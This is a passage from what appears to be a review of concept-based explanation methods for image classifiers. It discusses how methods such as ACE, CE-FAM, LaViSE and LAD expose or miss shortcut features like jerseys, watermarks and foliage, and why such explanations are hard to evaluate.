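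Using ACE, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the most important feature for "basketball" in an Inception-V3 was the players' jerseys, not the ball. They checked 50 training images and found jerseys in 48 of them. They also pasted examples of each class's four most important features at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes they studied, the network classified more than 80% of these collages correctly. In their examples, jerseys seemed to be enough for the network to predict "basketball". The collage test gives stronger evidence than a recognisable cluster because it shows how the network responds to a feature without its usual surroundings.

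CE-FAM helped explain a mistake in a similar way. A ResNet50 had classified an indigo bunting, a blue bird, as a goldfinch. The word "yellow" had a large negative contribution to the score for indigo bunting. When Kuroki and Yamasaki covered the yellow regions, the network gave the correct answer.

Yang and colleagues used LaViSE to look for bias in a whole dataset. They trained a network to classify the gender of people in COCO photographs and compared how often each channel was active for men and for women. The channels with the largest differences included ones that LaViSE named "baseball", "white" and "food", the last two of which aren't COCO labels. COCO's annotations provide a useful independent check. Where a name matched a label, the gender ratio from the channel correlated highly with the ratio from the annotations.

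Boubekki and colleagues clustered a ResNet18's activations for all the training photographs of birds in STL-10 and extracted ten groups. One group contained heads, tails, long feathers, eyes and, in one photograph, a watermark. They suggest that the network treats all of these as signs of a bird, but saliency methods gave conflicting estimates of the group's importance. For correctly classified images, LRP gave it a higher average attribution than the other groups (0.328 compared with 0.182), while Grad-CAM++ gave it a lower one (0.367 compared with 0.428). Removing the watermark and rerunning the network would test more directly whether the watermark affects the prediction. Naming features can also mislead, because calling this group "bird parts" would hide the watermark.

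In all these cases, the researchers interpreted the features themselves. These examples show that people can find a shortcut, but not how often they miss one or see one that isn't there. Measuring those error rates would require networks with and without a planted shortcut, and participants who don't know which is which. The coloured patches in Hesse and colleagues' skin images were a planted shortcut, but the researchers knew about them from the start.

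*Post-hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, a 2022 paper by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, addresses this problem. Cafagna and colleagues cite it as a sign of how hard explanations are to evaluate. Unknown correlations are harder to detect than suspected ones. Someone who suspects a watermark can search the heat maps for it or cover it up, but without that suspicion they have to notice it among dozens of features. Some shortcuts, such as a slight blur over the whole photograph, have no specific region to highlight.

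Methods that start with a list of words can miss features that aren't on the list, which is part of the problem that extraction without labels was supposed to solve. LAD's phrases for "basketball" include "crowd in the background", so they can cover common surroundings. But a language model that produces phrases from the class name is unlikely to include a watermark that happens to appear in the dataset. The watermark's activations would then end up in a factor with some other name or in the residual.

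A fluent explanation can also make a shortcut sound like good reasoning. In LLEXICORP's chameleon example, the summary presents leaves and stems, which aren't part of the animal, as the American chameleon's natural habitat and as support for a confident classification. A user might find this reassuring, but a network that relies on foliage could fail to recognise a chameleon on a brick wall.
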